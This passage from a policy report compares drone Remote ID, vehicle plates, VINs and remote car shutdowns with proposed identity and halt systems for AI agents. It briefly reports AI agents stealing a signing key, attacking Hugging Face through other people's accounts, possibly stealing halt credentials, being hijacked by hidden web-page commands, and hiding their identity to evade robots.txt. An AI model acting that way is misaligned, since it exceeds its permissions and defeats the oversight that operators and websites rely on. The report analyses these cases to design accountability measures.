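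Enforcement has been light. The FAA (2026) announced in February 2026 that it had fined 18 drone operations between $1,771 and $36,770 for violations between 2023 and 2025, and had suspended or revoked the licences of eight pilots. Its examples include flights near a wildfire, over a music festival and close to Mar-a-Lago, but none concerns a missing Remote ID broadcast.

DroneXL (2026) reports that every fined pilot lacked a commercial drone certificate and had not registered the drone as required. A search of the register would therefore not have found them, however well their drones broadcast. Remote ID might still have led an officer to where they stood, but investigators had other ways of finding pilots before the rule took effect. An earlier round of proposed FAA penalties included $32,700 for a flight in September 2021, two years before pilots had to broadcast. The improperly registered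 drone came so close to a sheriff's helicopter that the crew had to abandon a search for a burglary suspect.

The FAA has since become stricter. According to the Federal Register (2026), the agency used to require only corrective steps from careless but cooperative pilots. Since January 2026 it has had to take legal action whenever a flight endangers the public, breaks an airspace restriction or furthers another crime. In April it added a fast settlement scheme that lets first-time offenders accept a reduced penalty within ten days if they give up their right to appeal. Skores (2026) reported in *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* that police also arrested people and seized drones around the 2026 World Cup. These arrests are weak evidence that Remote ID works, since police also find drones by eye, radar and other sensors.

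### The police and the register

In 2024, GAO examined whether police could use Remote ID data and found that many hardly knew it existed. The FAA had given tribal, state and local police no guidance on using it. GAO spoke to only seven law enforcement agencies, not chosen as a representative sample, but federal officials agreed that local police might know less about the technology.

To get a name from the register, an officer who had picked up a drone's serial number had to send it to one of the FAA's law enforcement liaison agents. In January 2024 the whole country had 25 of these agents, who also worked on drug smuggling by air. They typically replied within 48 hours, and all seven agencies told GAO that this would significantly delay their response. One big-city police department had expected direct access to the register once the pilots' deadline passed, but did not get it. The FAA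 was opening the register to about 6,000 of its own inspectors and technicians. That would have given officers more people to ask, but they still would not have received a name while the drone was in the air.

When people across the northeastern United States reported mysterious drones in late 2024, local police still could not search the FAA's registration data themselves, according to Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool*.

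By January 2026 the FAA had built an interface, DiSCVR, that lets authorised users retrieve a drone's registration and flight authorisation. DHS signed an agreement to use it. The Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, declined to take part and has no direct access. In March, at a conference in Virginia, the FAA showed state and local police an app that displays registration data for drones flying nearby. GAO therefore marked its recommendations on police guidance and on the interface as carried out. Its recommendation that DHS plan its own app, which DHS had expected to finish by August 2025, is still open. So five years after the rule, some officers can quickly find the name a drone is registered under, but GAO does not say how many departments have the tool.

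The law on receiving drones' identification broadcasts is also clearer. In an opinion completed on 24 November 2026, the Justice Department concluded that police who receive these public broadcasts generally do not violate the federal Wiretap Act, according to IANS's *US Justice Department clarifies police powers in detecting drones* (2026). State eavesdropping laws may still apply.

### The privacy challenge

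Tyler Brennan, a drone user, and his drone shop, RaceDayQuads, asked a court to strike down the rule. They argued that it amounted to constant government surveillance without a warrant and so violated the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. The case, formally *Brennan v. Dickson*, is often called *RaceDayQuads v. FAA*.

The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge in July 2022, mainly because people almost always fly drones in public, where they can't reasonably expect the drone's location to be private (D.C. Circuit, 2022). The court also stressed that the rule gives the public no access to owners' personal details, requires police who seek those details to respect due process, and does not provide for storing the data for later searches. Because Brennan had challenged the rule as a whole, the court did not have to decide whether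 some particular use of the data might be unlawful.

Brendan Schulman, a drone policy expert, told DroneXL (2022) that the court's repeated mention that the broadcast was local was "very interesting". The 2019 proposal would probably have been harder to defend on these grounds because it involved transmissions over the internet to suppliers.

Two of the limits matter less now than they did in 2022. In September 2023 the FAA widened its policy on sharing the register with police. It had shared information for matters connected with its own enforcement, and can now share it for an investigation of any violation of law. The rule also doesn't stop people who receive the signals from storing them, though it doesn't provide for storage itself. SkySafe's 30 days of nationwide signals show that a company with enough receivers can assemble much of the record that the FAA decided not to create.

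### False broadcasts and signatures

A basic Remote ID broadcast contains no proof of where it came from. Part 89 requires manufacturers to make the equipment hard to tamper with and to include error correction, which repairs messages garbled by noise, but it does not require a digital signature. Making a drone's own transmitter tamper-resistant doesn't prevent someone from using a separate transmitter to send false messages in the same public format. Those messages can describe a drone that doesn't exist or copy a real drone's serial number.

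*DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (2022) showed that outsiders could read the identification signal used by DJI, the largest drone manufacturer. The FAA wants outsiders to read Remote ID, so forgery matters more there than secrecy. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) explains that many small drones can't reliably sense other aircraft and could use Remote ID to avoid collisions, in which case a false position could bring two of them too close together. *TBRD* (2025) simulated such attacks on a swarm of four drones and found that false messages, and genuine ones that an attacker had recorded or relayed from elsewhere, could disrupt the swarm's coordinated flight. This is evidence of how drones would respond if they trusted the broadcasts, but it doesn't show how often anyone forges them today.

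The IETF, which is also developing the signed web requests for agents, has designed the Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP) for signing drone broadcasts and published its architecture as RFC 9434 in 2023. Each drone has its own key pair, and its identifier is a short code computed from the public key. A forger who copies the identifier can't substitute her own public key, because it would produce a different identifier. The drone broadcasts a statement signed by a registrar confirming its registration, along with signatures over its recent messages. An officer whose phone already holds the registrar's public key can check them all offline. The registrar keeps the owner's name and discloses it only to people entitled to see it.

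Digital signatures are too large to fit in a basic Remote ID message. The message is 25 bytes long, while the signatures that DRIP normally uses take up 64, so a drone has to spread each signature over several messages. A receiver that misses one of them may have to wait for the next signature. Computing signatures also takes time, and in *TBRD*'s comparison one signature took 1.2 seconds, longer than the one-second interval between compulsory broadcasts. DRIP reduces the burden by letting one signature cover a batch of messages.

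*TBRD* replaces signatures with a less demanding method called TESLA. Before the flight, the drone's software creates a chain of secret keys and gives a service supplier a value, called a commitment, that receivers can later use to check the keys. The drone marks each message with a code made from a key it hasn't yet revealed, then broadcasts the key a little later. The receiver confirms that the key fits the commitment and that the code fits the message. A forger can't use a revealed key to fake a message, because receivers reject any message that arrives after its key is due. In the comparison, computing a code took 10 milliseconds, and authentication added half as much data as signatures did. But the receiver has to wait a moment before it can trust a message, its clock must roughly agree with the drone's, and a service supplier must provide the commitment.

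Neither method can establish that a position is true, because a drone with a faulty or manipulated satellite receiver will sign the wrong coordinates. *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* (2026) proposes an independent check based on the strength of the radio signal, which weakens with distance.

The US, EU and UK rules do not require Remote ID broadcasts to be signed. A manufacturer that adds signatures anyway bears the cost but gains little as long as receivers must also accept unsigned broadcasts from other manufacturers' drones.

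### Remote ID does not stop a drone

A police officer who finds the pilot can tell her to land, but Remote ID provides no way to bring the drone down if the officer can't find her. The November 2026 Justice Department opinion concerns detection and did not create a general power to disable drones.

Stopping a drone by force requires separate legal authority, which state and local police have under the SAFER SKIES Act. Officers must train at an FBI centre in Huntsville, Alabama, before they may use it to interfere with a drone. *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that staff from only 46 agencies had received this training by July 2026. The Chamber wants more training sites. *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that police forces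 also need funding, accreditation and written policies. Charles Werner, who directs the non-profit DroneResponders, told Wilkinson that police forces will have to keep changing their tactics and perhaps their equipment as drones evolve.

### What carries over to AI agents

The first lesson for agent IDs is that an ID should lead quickly to its operator. The FAA's broadcast format was open from the start, but police could not quickly look up the name behind a serial number. A 48-hour reply would be even worse for agents. If Hugging Face had picked up a valid agent ID when the attack began on 11 July, and a registrar had taken 48 hours to name OpenAI, the answer would have arrived on 13 July, the attack's last day. An ID that includes a working contact address for the operator avoids this wait.

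The rule that a drone can't take off without a working transmitter could also carry over to agents, with a host refusing to start any agent that has no valid credential. This would cost less than it did for drones because an agent needs no extra hardware, and operators would not have to wait for a module to come on sale. It would not stop people who run agents on their own computers and can change the software, just as the take-off lock does not stop someone who builds a drone from parts.

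The most immediately useful item in the drone broadcast is the control station's position, which can lead an officer to the pilot even if nobody registered the drone. AI agents have no equivalent, because the location of the server that sends an agent's request is little help in identifying who is in charge of the agent. An agent ID would therefore depend entirely on the link from identifier to operator, which is the part of Remote ID that took longest to work.

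A missing ID is also harder to notice on an AI agent than on a drone. People can see or hear a drone that doesn't broadcast, and radar can detect it. Justice Department officials told GAO that Remote ID may help the FBI distinguish registered drones from unregistered ones that may have a criminal purpose. A website may not detect an agent that has no ID.

A drone can be in only one place, so if the same serial number is broadcast from two cities at once, at least one broadcast is false. An AI agent can run as many copies at once, so finding the same agent ID in several places doesn't show that any use of it is false unless each copy is given its own ID.

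Only people within radio range can pick up a drone's Remote ID broadcast, and the court in *RaceDayQuads* relied on the fact that drones fly in the open. Agents often do private things, such as reading a user's email or booking her a medical appointment, and the websites they visit routinely keep logs. A permanent agent ID would let those websites combine their records far more easily than neighbours could combine drone sightings from their phones. The court's reasoning therefore gives little support to a rule requiring permanent agent IDs.

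## What do number plates and remotely disabled cars show?

A police officer who reads a car's number plate can usually learn the registered keeper's name within seconds. It took about five years for some officers to get anything similar from drone Remote ID. Manufacturers and lenders have been able to disable some cars remotely for years, so cars also provide evidence about shutdowns. Since July 2026, California's emergency officials have been able to make a company direct its driverless cars out of an area.

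### A permanent number and a visible plate

One of a car's two identifiers is the vehicle identification number (VIN), which the manufacturer assigns and which stays with the car for life. The US rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements* (2014), sets its length at 17 characters and requires any company that later alters the vehicle to use the original number. Importers must also keep that number, under a neighbouring section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014).

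According to NISR's *Vehicle Identification Number (VIN)*, a guide to the format, a VIN has three sections, which identify the manufacturer, the type of vehicle and the individual vehicle. Chan and colleagues sketch an agent ID with a similar layout, in which a system identifier is followed by an instance identifier. Manufacturers may not use the letters I, O and Q in VINs, because they are easy to mistake for 1 and 0. VINs can also run short, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2008), had to revise the format to secure enough of them for at least another 30 years. Agents would need far more identifiers, since one operator might start more instances in a day than a carmaker builds cars in a year, but longer identifiers take almost no extra computing resources.

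The other identifier is the number plate, which people and cameras can read from a distance. A government register links the plate to the VIN and to the person responsible for the car. An owner can change the plate, for example by buying a personalised number, but the VIN stays the same. As with drones, a bystander can read the identifier but can't normally look up the name registered to it.

The register stays fairly accurate because owners need it for other things. In the United Kingdom, an insurer covers a car under its registration number and enters the policy in a database that police can search. Once a car is a few years old, it needs a yearly inspection, at which the tester records its identity and mileage. A seller who doesn't tell the licensing agency about a sale will receive the new owner's speeding fines. The buyer has good reason to check the car's VIN against the papers, because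 a mismatch may mean that the car is stolen and that the police will take it back. Rules vary among American states, and some require no regular inspection, but owners there also need registration papers to insure or sell a car.

None of these checks is especially strong by itself, but together they make an unregistered car awkward to own. Most of the people who carry them out do so to protect their own money. Hobby drones go through few such checks after purchase, which may be one reason the pilots the FAA fined in February had not registered their drones properly.

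### What a check digit proves

The ninth character of a North American VIN is a check digit, computed from the other sixteen. J. J. Keller's *General requirements* (2025), a more recent copy of the US rule, shows that the check digit must appear on the vehicle and on the transfer documents the manufacturer prepares. A clerk can therefore test a number for mistakes without looking it up in a register.

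FAXVIN's *VIN Validator & Check Digit Calculator* explains the method:

1. Replace each letter with a number from a fixed table, in which A is 1, B is 2 and so on. Digits keep their own value.
2. Multiply each value by the weight for its position. From left to right, the weights are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 10, 0, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The zero belongs to the check digit itself.
3. Add the results and divide by 11. The remainder should equal the ninth character, with X standing for a remainder of 10.

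Programmers often try this on a number made of seventeen ones. Each value is 1, so the total is the sum of the weights, 89. Dividing 89 by 11 leaves a remainder of 1. The ninth character is also 1, so the number passes.

If a clerk types the second character as 2 instead of 1, the total rises by that position's weight of 7 to 96, the remainder becomes 8 and the number fails. The method catches any single digit mistyped as another. Such an error changes the total by the position's weight times the difference between the two digits. Both are smaller than 11, and because 11 is prime, their product can't be a multiple of 11, so the remainder always changes. The method misses an A typed for a 1, because both count as 1.

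The check does not prevent forgery. Anyone can make up sixteen characters and calculate the missing one, and a number chosen at random has about a one-in-eleven chance of passing. A thief can do better by copying the VIN of a real car of the same model and colour. The copied number passes the check, and a search of the register finds a genuine car with a clean history. Only someone who notices that two cars have the same number, or finds signs of tampering on the metal, will discover the fraud.

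A check digit attached to an agent ID would have the same weakness, but an agent can prove its identity with a digital signature. A perfect copy of a number plate works as well as the original because a plate can't sign anything.

### Cloned and unreadable plates

More than 18,000 cameras in the United Kingdom read about 90 million plates a day, according to Road Safety GB's *“Explosive” report lays bare the threat posed by ghost plates* (2025). Drivers can defeat the cameras with cloned plates, which copy the registration of a legitimate vehicle, or ghost plates, which have a transparent film that hides the number from cameras, according to the UK government's announcement *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team*. Some drivers remove the plate.

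The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Transport Safety, an informal group of MPs and peers, published an inquiry into the problem in December 2025. Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *Ghosts on the road* reports the inquiry's estimate that as many as one in fifteen vehicles may have illegally modified plates. The country has roughly 42 million licensed vehicles, so that would be nearly three million. IOTA's *MPs warn one-in-15 vehicles have illegal number plates* (2025) adds that new technology identified more than 4,000 non-compliant plates at one location in Birmingham in two weeks.

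These figures don't show how common cloning is. The estimate of one in fifteen includes every kind of modified plate, and the Birmingham count doesn't give the share of passing vehicles that broke the rules. The inquiry's funders also had a stake in its subject. They were the RAC motoring organisation, a plate manufacturers' association and the Motor Insurers' Bureau, according to Regtransfers, which sells personalised plates. Even if the true share is several times lower, hundreds of thousands of vehicles have plates that cameras may misread or miss.

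Carwow's *What are ‘ghost’ and ‘cloned’ plates* (2026) lists motives for using false plates, including avoiding parking charges, clean-air charges and speeding penalties, as well as crimes such as fuel theft and drug dealing. Most of the charges now depend on cameras. The more authorities bill people automatically by plate, the more a driver saves with a false one. Agent IDs could have the same problem. If websites gave agents with a good record cheaper or faster service, a copied or stolen ID would be worth more.

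Unlike a ghost plate, which deprives the authorities of a fine, a cloned plate sends the fine to somebody else. Innocent drivers have faced penalties, debt collectors and in some cases police investigations, according to Wheels Within Wales' *Criminals using illegal number plates face tougher times*. They then have to show that their car was elsewhere. If somebody copied an operator's agent ID, the operator would be in a similar position, because websites might block its own agents for what the impostor did.

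The same article reports that some businesses that make plates and handle customers' identity documents had owners or staff with serious convictions, including for fraud. British law requires customers to prove their identity and their right to the number, but these checks are only as reliable as the shop that does them. Agent IDs would have the same problem if many companies could issue them and nobody audited the issuers.

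The government has so far relied mainly on enforcement. Drivers risk a fine of up to £1,000 for an incorrectly displayed plate, and ministers have funded a new policing team to pursue offenders. RAC's *Parliamentary group uncovers widespread number plate illegality, putting national security at risk* (2025) reports that the parliamentary group recommended going further, with a standard plate with security features, far fewer licensed sellers, regular audits, higher fines, penalty points, and seizure of repeat offenders' vehicles. Security features would make plates harder to copy, but a camera that reads only the characters might not detect that the features were missing.

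### Disabling a single car

A number plate helps police find a driver but can't stop the car. Some manufacturers have added that ability for stolen vehicles. General Motors' OnStar service introduced a slowdown feature with its 2009 models. The owner reports the theft, the police confirm that they can see the car, and an OnStar employee sends a command that gradually reduces engine power while the brakes and steering keep working. The police can't send the command themselves and have to ask the company, which can first check that the car is stolen and that the road is clear enough.

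Lenders use a simpler device, the starter interrupt, which stops a parked car from starting but doesn't cut the engine of a moving one. Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, required buyers who could not otherwise get credit to have one installed under the dashboard. ABA Journal's *Rogue Repo Man Allegedly Disabled 100 Cars Remotely in Hack Attack* explains that the device could sound the horn or disable the ignition when a customer missed payments. The commands travelled over the pager network, according to iTnews' *Employee’s online attack immobilises almost 100 cars*.

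In February 2010, customers of a car dealership who had done nothing wrong began to find their cars dead or their horns sounding uncontrollably. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reports that some had to call tow trucks and others missed work and lost pay. The dealership at first blamed mechanical failure. In March, police arrested a 20-year-old former employee and charged him with breach of computer security.

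The dealership had closed the former employee's account when it laid him off. *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier, 2010) recounts that he allegedly got in with another employee's login. He first searched for particular customers by name, then found the list of all 1,100 customers whose cars had the device and began working through it alphabetically. He had reached more than 100 cars by the time he stopped, according to the police, though iTnews reports just over 80.

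The trouble ended only when the dealership reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010). The dealership later switched the system off. Closing a departing employee's account is standard practice, but it failed here because the former employee apparently knew a colleague's password. The system required nothing more, and one ordinary login could disable every car on the list.

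Several simple precautions could have limited the damage. The system could have blocked commands to disable the car of anyone whose payments were up to date, or required a second employee's approval after the first few cars in a day. It could also have alerted a manager when one account sent dozens of commands, which would have given the dealership less reason to look for a mechanical fault.

A system for halting AI agents would need the same precautions, and probably stronger ones, because one account might be able to halt many thousands of agents belonging to many companies. OpenAI's test agents stole a signing key in July, so an agent could also plausibly try to steal the credentials that control a halt.

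### Clearing a fleet out of the way

Driverless taxis raise a different problem because they have no driver for a police officer to wave on. California addresses this through a 2024 law, AB 1777, and regulations that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, provide a two-way voice link, and give responders access to a manual override so that they can move a vehicle.

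Local emergency officials can also send a company an emergency geofencing message, marking an area that its vehicles must leave or avoid. Plural Policy, a service that tracks legislation, dates this power from 1 July 2026. The company then has two minutes to instruct its fleet, though a car stuck in traffic may take much longer to leave. The official sets how long the restriction lasts and can extend it. The DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it amended its definition of the area to match the law, after commenters objected that the draft would have demanded more.

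The official never controls a car directly, and the company works out how each car should leave. A stolen police password would therefore not let anyone drive the cars. It might still let someone send a false geofencing message, so the company must be able to confirm that each message comes from an authorised official.

On the same date, police officers gained a separate power to issue a company a notice of noncompliance when they see its driverless car break a traffic law. The notice states the alleged violation and when and where it happened. A DMV spokesperson told the Miami Herald that the notices fill a gap in how the state deals with moving violations by autonomous vehicles. The company must pass each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, according to Particle's *California Will Let Police Ticket Driverless Cars Starting July 1*.

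When the legislature passed AB 1777, critics pointed out that the bill attached no consequence to a notice, according to Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers. The DMV's regulations partly meet this objection by letting the agency limit the size of a company's fleet, restrict where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive, or suspend its permit. But a notice doesn't automatically lead to any of these penalties.

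### Blackouts, fireworks and freeways

An earlier power outage in San Francisco showed why a 30-second answer might matter. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recorded nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

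KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder line 31 times and at least once waited 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, found that at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo apologised and said that a surge in requests for remote help from its own cars had slowed its responses to everyone. The company and the city agreed that they had relied too much on first responders to move disabled cars.

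On 4 July 2026, three days after the new duties took effect, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. Dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in the traffic afterwards. Some ran out of power and had to wait for tow trucks, but nobody was hurt, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In a letter asking the state for tougher standards, Mayor Daniel Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides had not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Waymo's statement to the broadcaster did not address this claim.

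Firefighters can scan a QR code on a Waymo car to report that it is in the way, but Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department told ABC7 San Francisco in *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) that this works only some of the time. He also described fire engines ending up nose to nose with a Waymo that had detected the siren and stopped. The department has collected 31 internal reports of incidents involving driverless cars over several years. That is too few to measure how often the problem occurs, and officers may not write up every case.

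According to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*, the city kept Waymo and its competitor Zoox out of a large area along the northern waterfront in October during Fleet Week, a naval festival with an air show. Officials had used such limits at other big events but never at this one. A restriction agreed days ahead is much easier to follow than an order that arrives while a building is burning, so Fleet Week shows little about how well the two-minute rule works.

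On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an imminent hazard. This is the state's strongest action so far, and it needed no technical switch. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and that another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo may still test on freeways with a specialist in the car, but must show that its vehicles can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it resumes freeway service.

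Waymo then suspended freeway driving in the rest of the country, although the DMV has no authority outside California. The company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The DMV could restrict Waymo in California because the company needs a DMV permit to operate there, and it could stop one risky activity without taking every robotaxi off the road.

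IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that another California law, SB 1246, will allow local penalties of up to $10,000 from 2028 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. That threshold would have covered the ambulance delayed for 40 minutes in December, but it excludes ten-minute delays, which can also be fatal.

### Applying this to AI agents

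Vehicle identification has lasted because people can't easily insure, sell or drive a car without it. Agent IDs will probably last only if agents need them for routine tasks such as making payments, renting computing power or logging in to popular services. The next chapter considers which companies could require the IDs. Yearly inspections make no sense for an agent instance that may exist for ten minutes. But its operator lasts much longer, so an insurer or payment company could recheck the operator periodically while websites check the agent's signature at each transaction.

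The robotaxi cases also suggest that a halt system will be under the most strain when many agents fail at once. Agents that run on the same model can share a fault, just as Waymo's cars all met dark traffic signals on the same evening. A telephone line that staff normally answer in 30 seconds may then have an hour's queue. An operator would do better to accept halt requests as signed electronic messages that its software can check and sort, with staff handling only the doubtful ones.

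Most of the cars that blocked San Francisco's streets had already stopped, and they had to move to let fire engines through. Halting an agent can also cause problems. If the travel assistant halts after cancelling a customer's old flight but before booking the new one, the customer is left without a flight. A useful halt message would therefore need to specify whether the agent should stop at once, finish the current step, or withdraw from one website while carrying on elsewhere.

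## Would agents carry genuine IDs?

Unlike cars, AI agents need no ID for most of what they do. A genuine ID can be a disadvantage, because many websites block the agents they recognise. A law could require IDs, but its effect would depend on who runs the agent.

### Four groups of agents

An ID rule would be easiest to enforce against agents that large providers run, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. These companies are few and well known, a regulator can fine them, and one software update could give every copy of an agent an ID. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also require other companies' agents to carry IDs as a condition of using their models. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that nearly all relied on models from these three developers.

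Businesses that build agents on someone else's platform would probably comply too, if the platform handled most of what the rule required. Thirteen of the 30 agents are such platforms. Staufer and colleagues found that the platforms generally leave it to the business to tell people they are dealing with AI, so a rule would have to specify who attaches the ID and whose name it gives. A hotel with forty mistaken bookings needs the name of the travel company whose agent made them, not the name of the company's software supplier. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for more than 20% of web domains, has proposed that intermediaries pass along the operator's name with each request, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026).

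Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own computer is her own operator, so no company can attach an ID for her. Many hobbyists and researchers would presumably use an ID if websites requested one and it was free. Those who objected could delete the code that attaches it. A rule requiring IDs could affect them only through the websites, payment companies and cloud hosts they deal with.

Criminals would ignore the rule or use somebody else's ID. Agents acting without authority might do the same; the agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's accounts. The rule could still help indirectly, because lacking an ID becomes more suspicious as the share of honest agents with IDs grows. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a website, and ten are malicious and have no ID. If 4% of the honest agents have IDs, about 950 don't, and only one in 96 of the unidentified agents is malicious. If 95%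 of the honest agents have IDs, about 50 don't, and the share rises to one in six. Extra checks on unidentified agents would then be worthwhile, although a malicious agent could avoid them by posing as a human visitor.

### What agents do now

Current practice is close to the lower figure. eCommerceNews reports that D3 Research found that 95.8% of 2,175 known agents gave websites only a name to verify them by.

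Staufer and colleagues found somewhat better practice among the best-known products at the end of 2025. Seven of their 30 agents published a stable name and the IP addresses they used, so a website could check one against the other. Six looked like human visitors because they presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser and used home or local internet addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 agents, the study found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. The researchers relied on public documents and did not test the agents, so some may behave better or worse than these figures suggest.

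Websites now receive many more visits from agents. Fortune (2026) reports that bots of all kinds made 57.5% of webpage requests on Cloudflare's network in June. Cloudflare's chief executive had not expected bots to reach a majority until the end of 2027. The security firm HUMAN Security reports that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew about eightyfold (7,851%) in a year. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a much lower figure from Cloudflare, an increase of more than 1,700% in requests from AI agents. Both firms can count only the agents they recognise.

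Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to list the pages that a named bot should not open, but compliance is voluntary. Some AI bots are page fetchers, which load a page when a user asks a question. TollBit, which monitors bots and licenses content to AI firms, found that in the first half of 2026 about 15% of identified AI page fetchers opened pages that European sites had closed to them. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, opened closed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in their robots.txt files.

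OpenAI doesn't consider this a breach. It says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply when a user prompts the visit. Perplexity and Google take a similar view, while Anthropic promises to follow robots.txt in all cases. TollBit counts every visit to a page that robots.txt disallows as a bypass, whatever the company's policy. An impostor using a compliant bot's name can also make that bot appear to violate robots.txt.

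A small manual test gave a different ranking. Search Engine World's *Do AI assistants actually respect your robots.txt* reports that of 12 assistants, only ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity avoided a forbidden page. The test used one site on one occasion, so it is weak evidence of how often any of them complies.

Robots.txt also gives an agent a reason to hide its name, because a website can forbid only the bots it can name. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that Perplexity was using undeclared names and changing networks to read sites that had banned its declared crawler.

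### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. The user's browser makes every request to Amazon from the user's own account, so the assistant's requests look to Amazon like the customer's.

In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to identify its assistant, Comet, and that Perplexity had refused. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that Perplexity declined to use a name that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Amazon called Perplexity's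 conduct trespass with code rather than a lockpick in its complaint, and that Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a temporary injunction after finding strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports. The order would have kept Comet out of those accounts while the case continued, but stays prevented it from taking effect, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026).

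The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, threw out the order on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on the word "accesses" in the hacking law, which punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place in its latest ruling, on 10 September.

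The court did not decide whether a shopping agent has to identify itself. Ropes & Gray stress that the judges said they were not trying to create a legal regime for agents, and that a product might fare differently if its own servers contacted the website. ChatGPT Agent works that way, since it browses from a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. The court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

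The previous evening, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' passwords. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant can use passwords without seeing them.

If Muse doesn't identify itself, Amazon needs another way to recognise it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites research showing that websites can distinguish browsing agents from people by their behaviour, though the tests meant to keep agents out don't reliably do so. *Whose Agent Are You* (2026) presents a method that combines several such traces to attribute agents. These traces may reveal which product is visiting, but a developer can alter them, and they don't identify the person or company responsible.

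### When a genuine ID misleads

A thief who copies an operator's private key can sign requests that pass every check. A request from an unfamiliar place would not prove theft, because a real agent may run on rented servers in several countries. If websites sent the operator receipts for requests signed with its key, the operator could discover the theft by comparing them with its own records.

An operator with a good record could also rent out its ID. Chan and colleagues expect operators to be somewhat reluctant, since a borrower could ruin their reputation, but they compare the problem to an adult buying alcohol for a minor, which is hard to detect. Checking the signature would not reveal the rental, so the issuer would have to recheck who controls and pays for the agent, particularly after a sudden change in what the agent does or how much it does.

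A hijacked agent still carries its rightful operator's ID, but someone else controls it. Hidden commands on a web page might make the travel assistant book a suite in Madrid under a stranger's name. Staufer and colleagues report that in 2025 security researchers found a way for malicious pages to feed such commands to Comet. The hotel could catch the false booking by comparing it with a signed record of what the traveller approved, such as three nights in Lisbon for up to 450 euros. An attacker who stayed within those limits but steered the traveller to a worse hotel in Lisbon would pass this check, and the change might come to light only if she were asked to confirm the booking herself.

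Careless issuers can undermine every ID that depends on them, as happened with website certificates. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued these certificates, created hundreds of false ones, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped trusting the company, and it went bankrupt. Issuers now enter new certificates in public logs, where owners of web addresses can look for any they did not request. Agent IDs could have similar logs. Auditors could also test issuers by applying for IDs with false company papers.

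Chan and colleagues warn that people who rely too heavily on IDs may accuse an innocent user whose ID somebody has copied. They recommend that investigators never treat an ID as conclusive evidence, and that everyone who can read a compromised ID be able to see that it is compromised.

### What the law already requires

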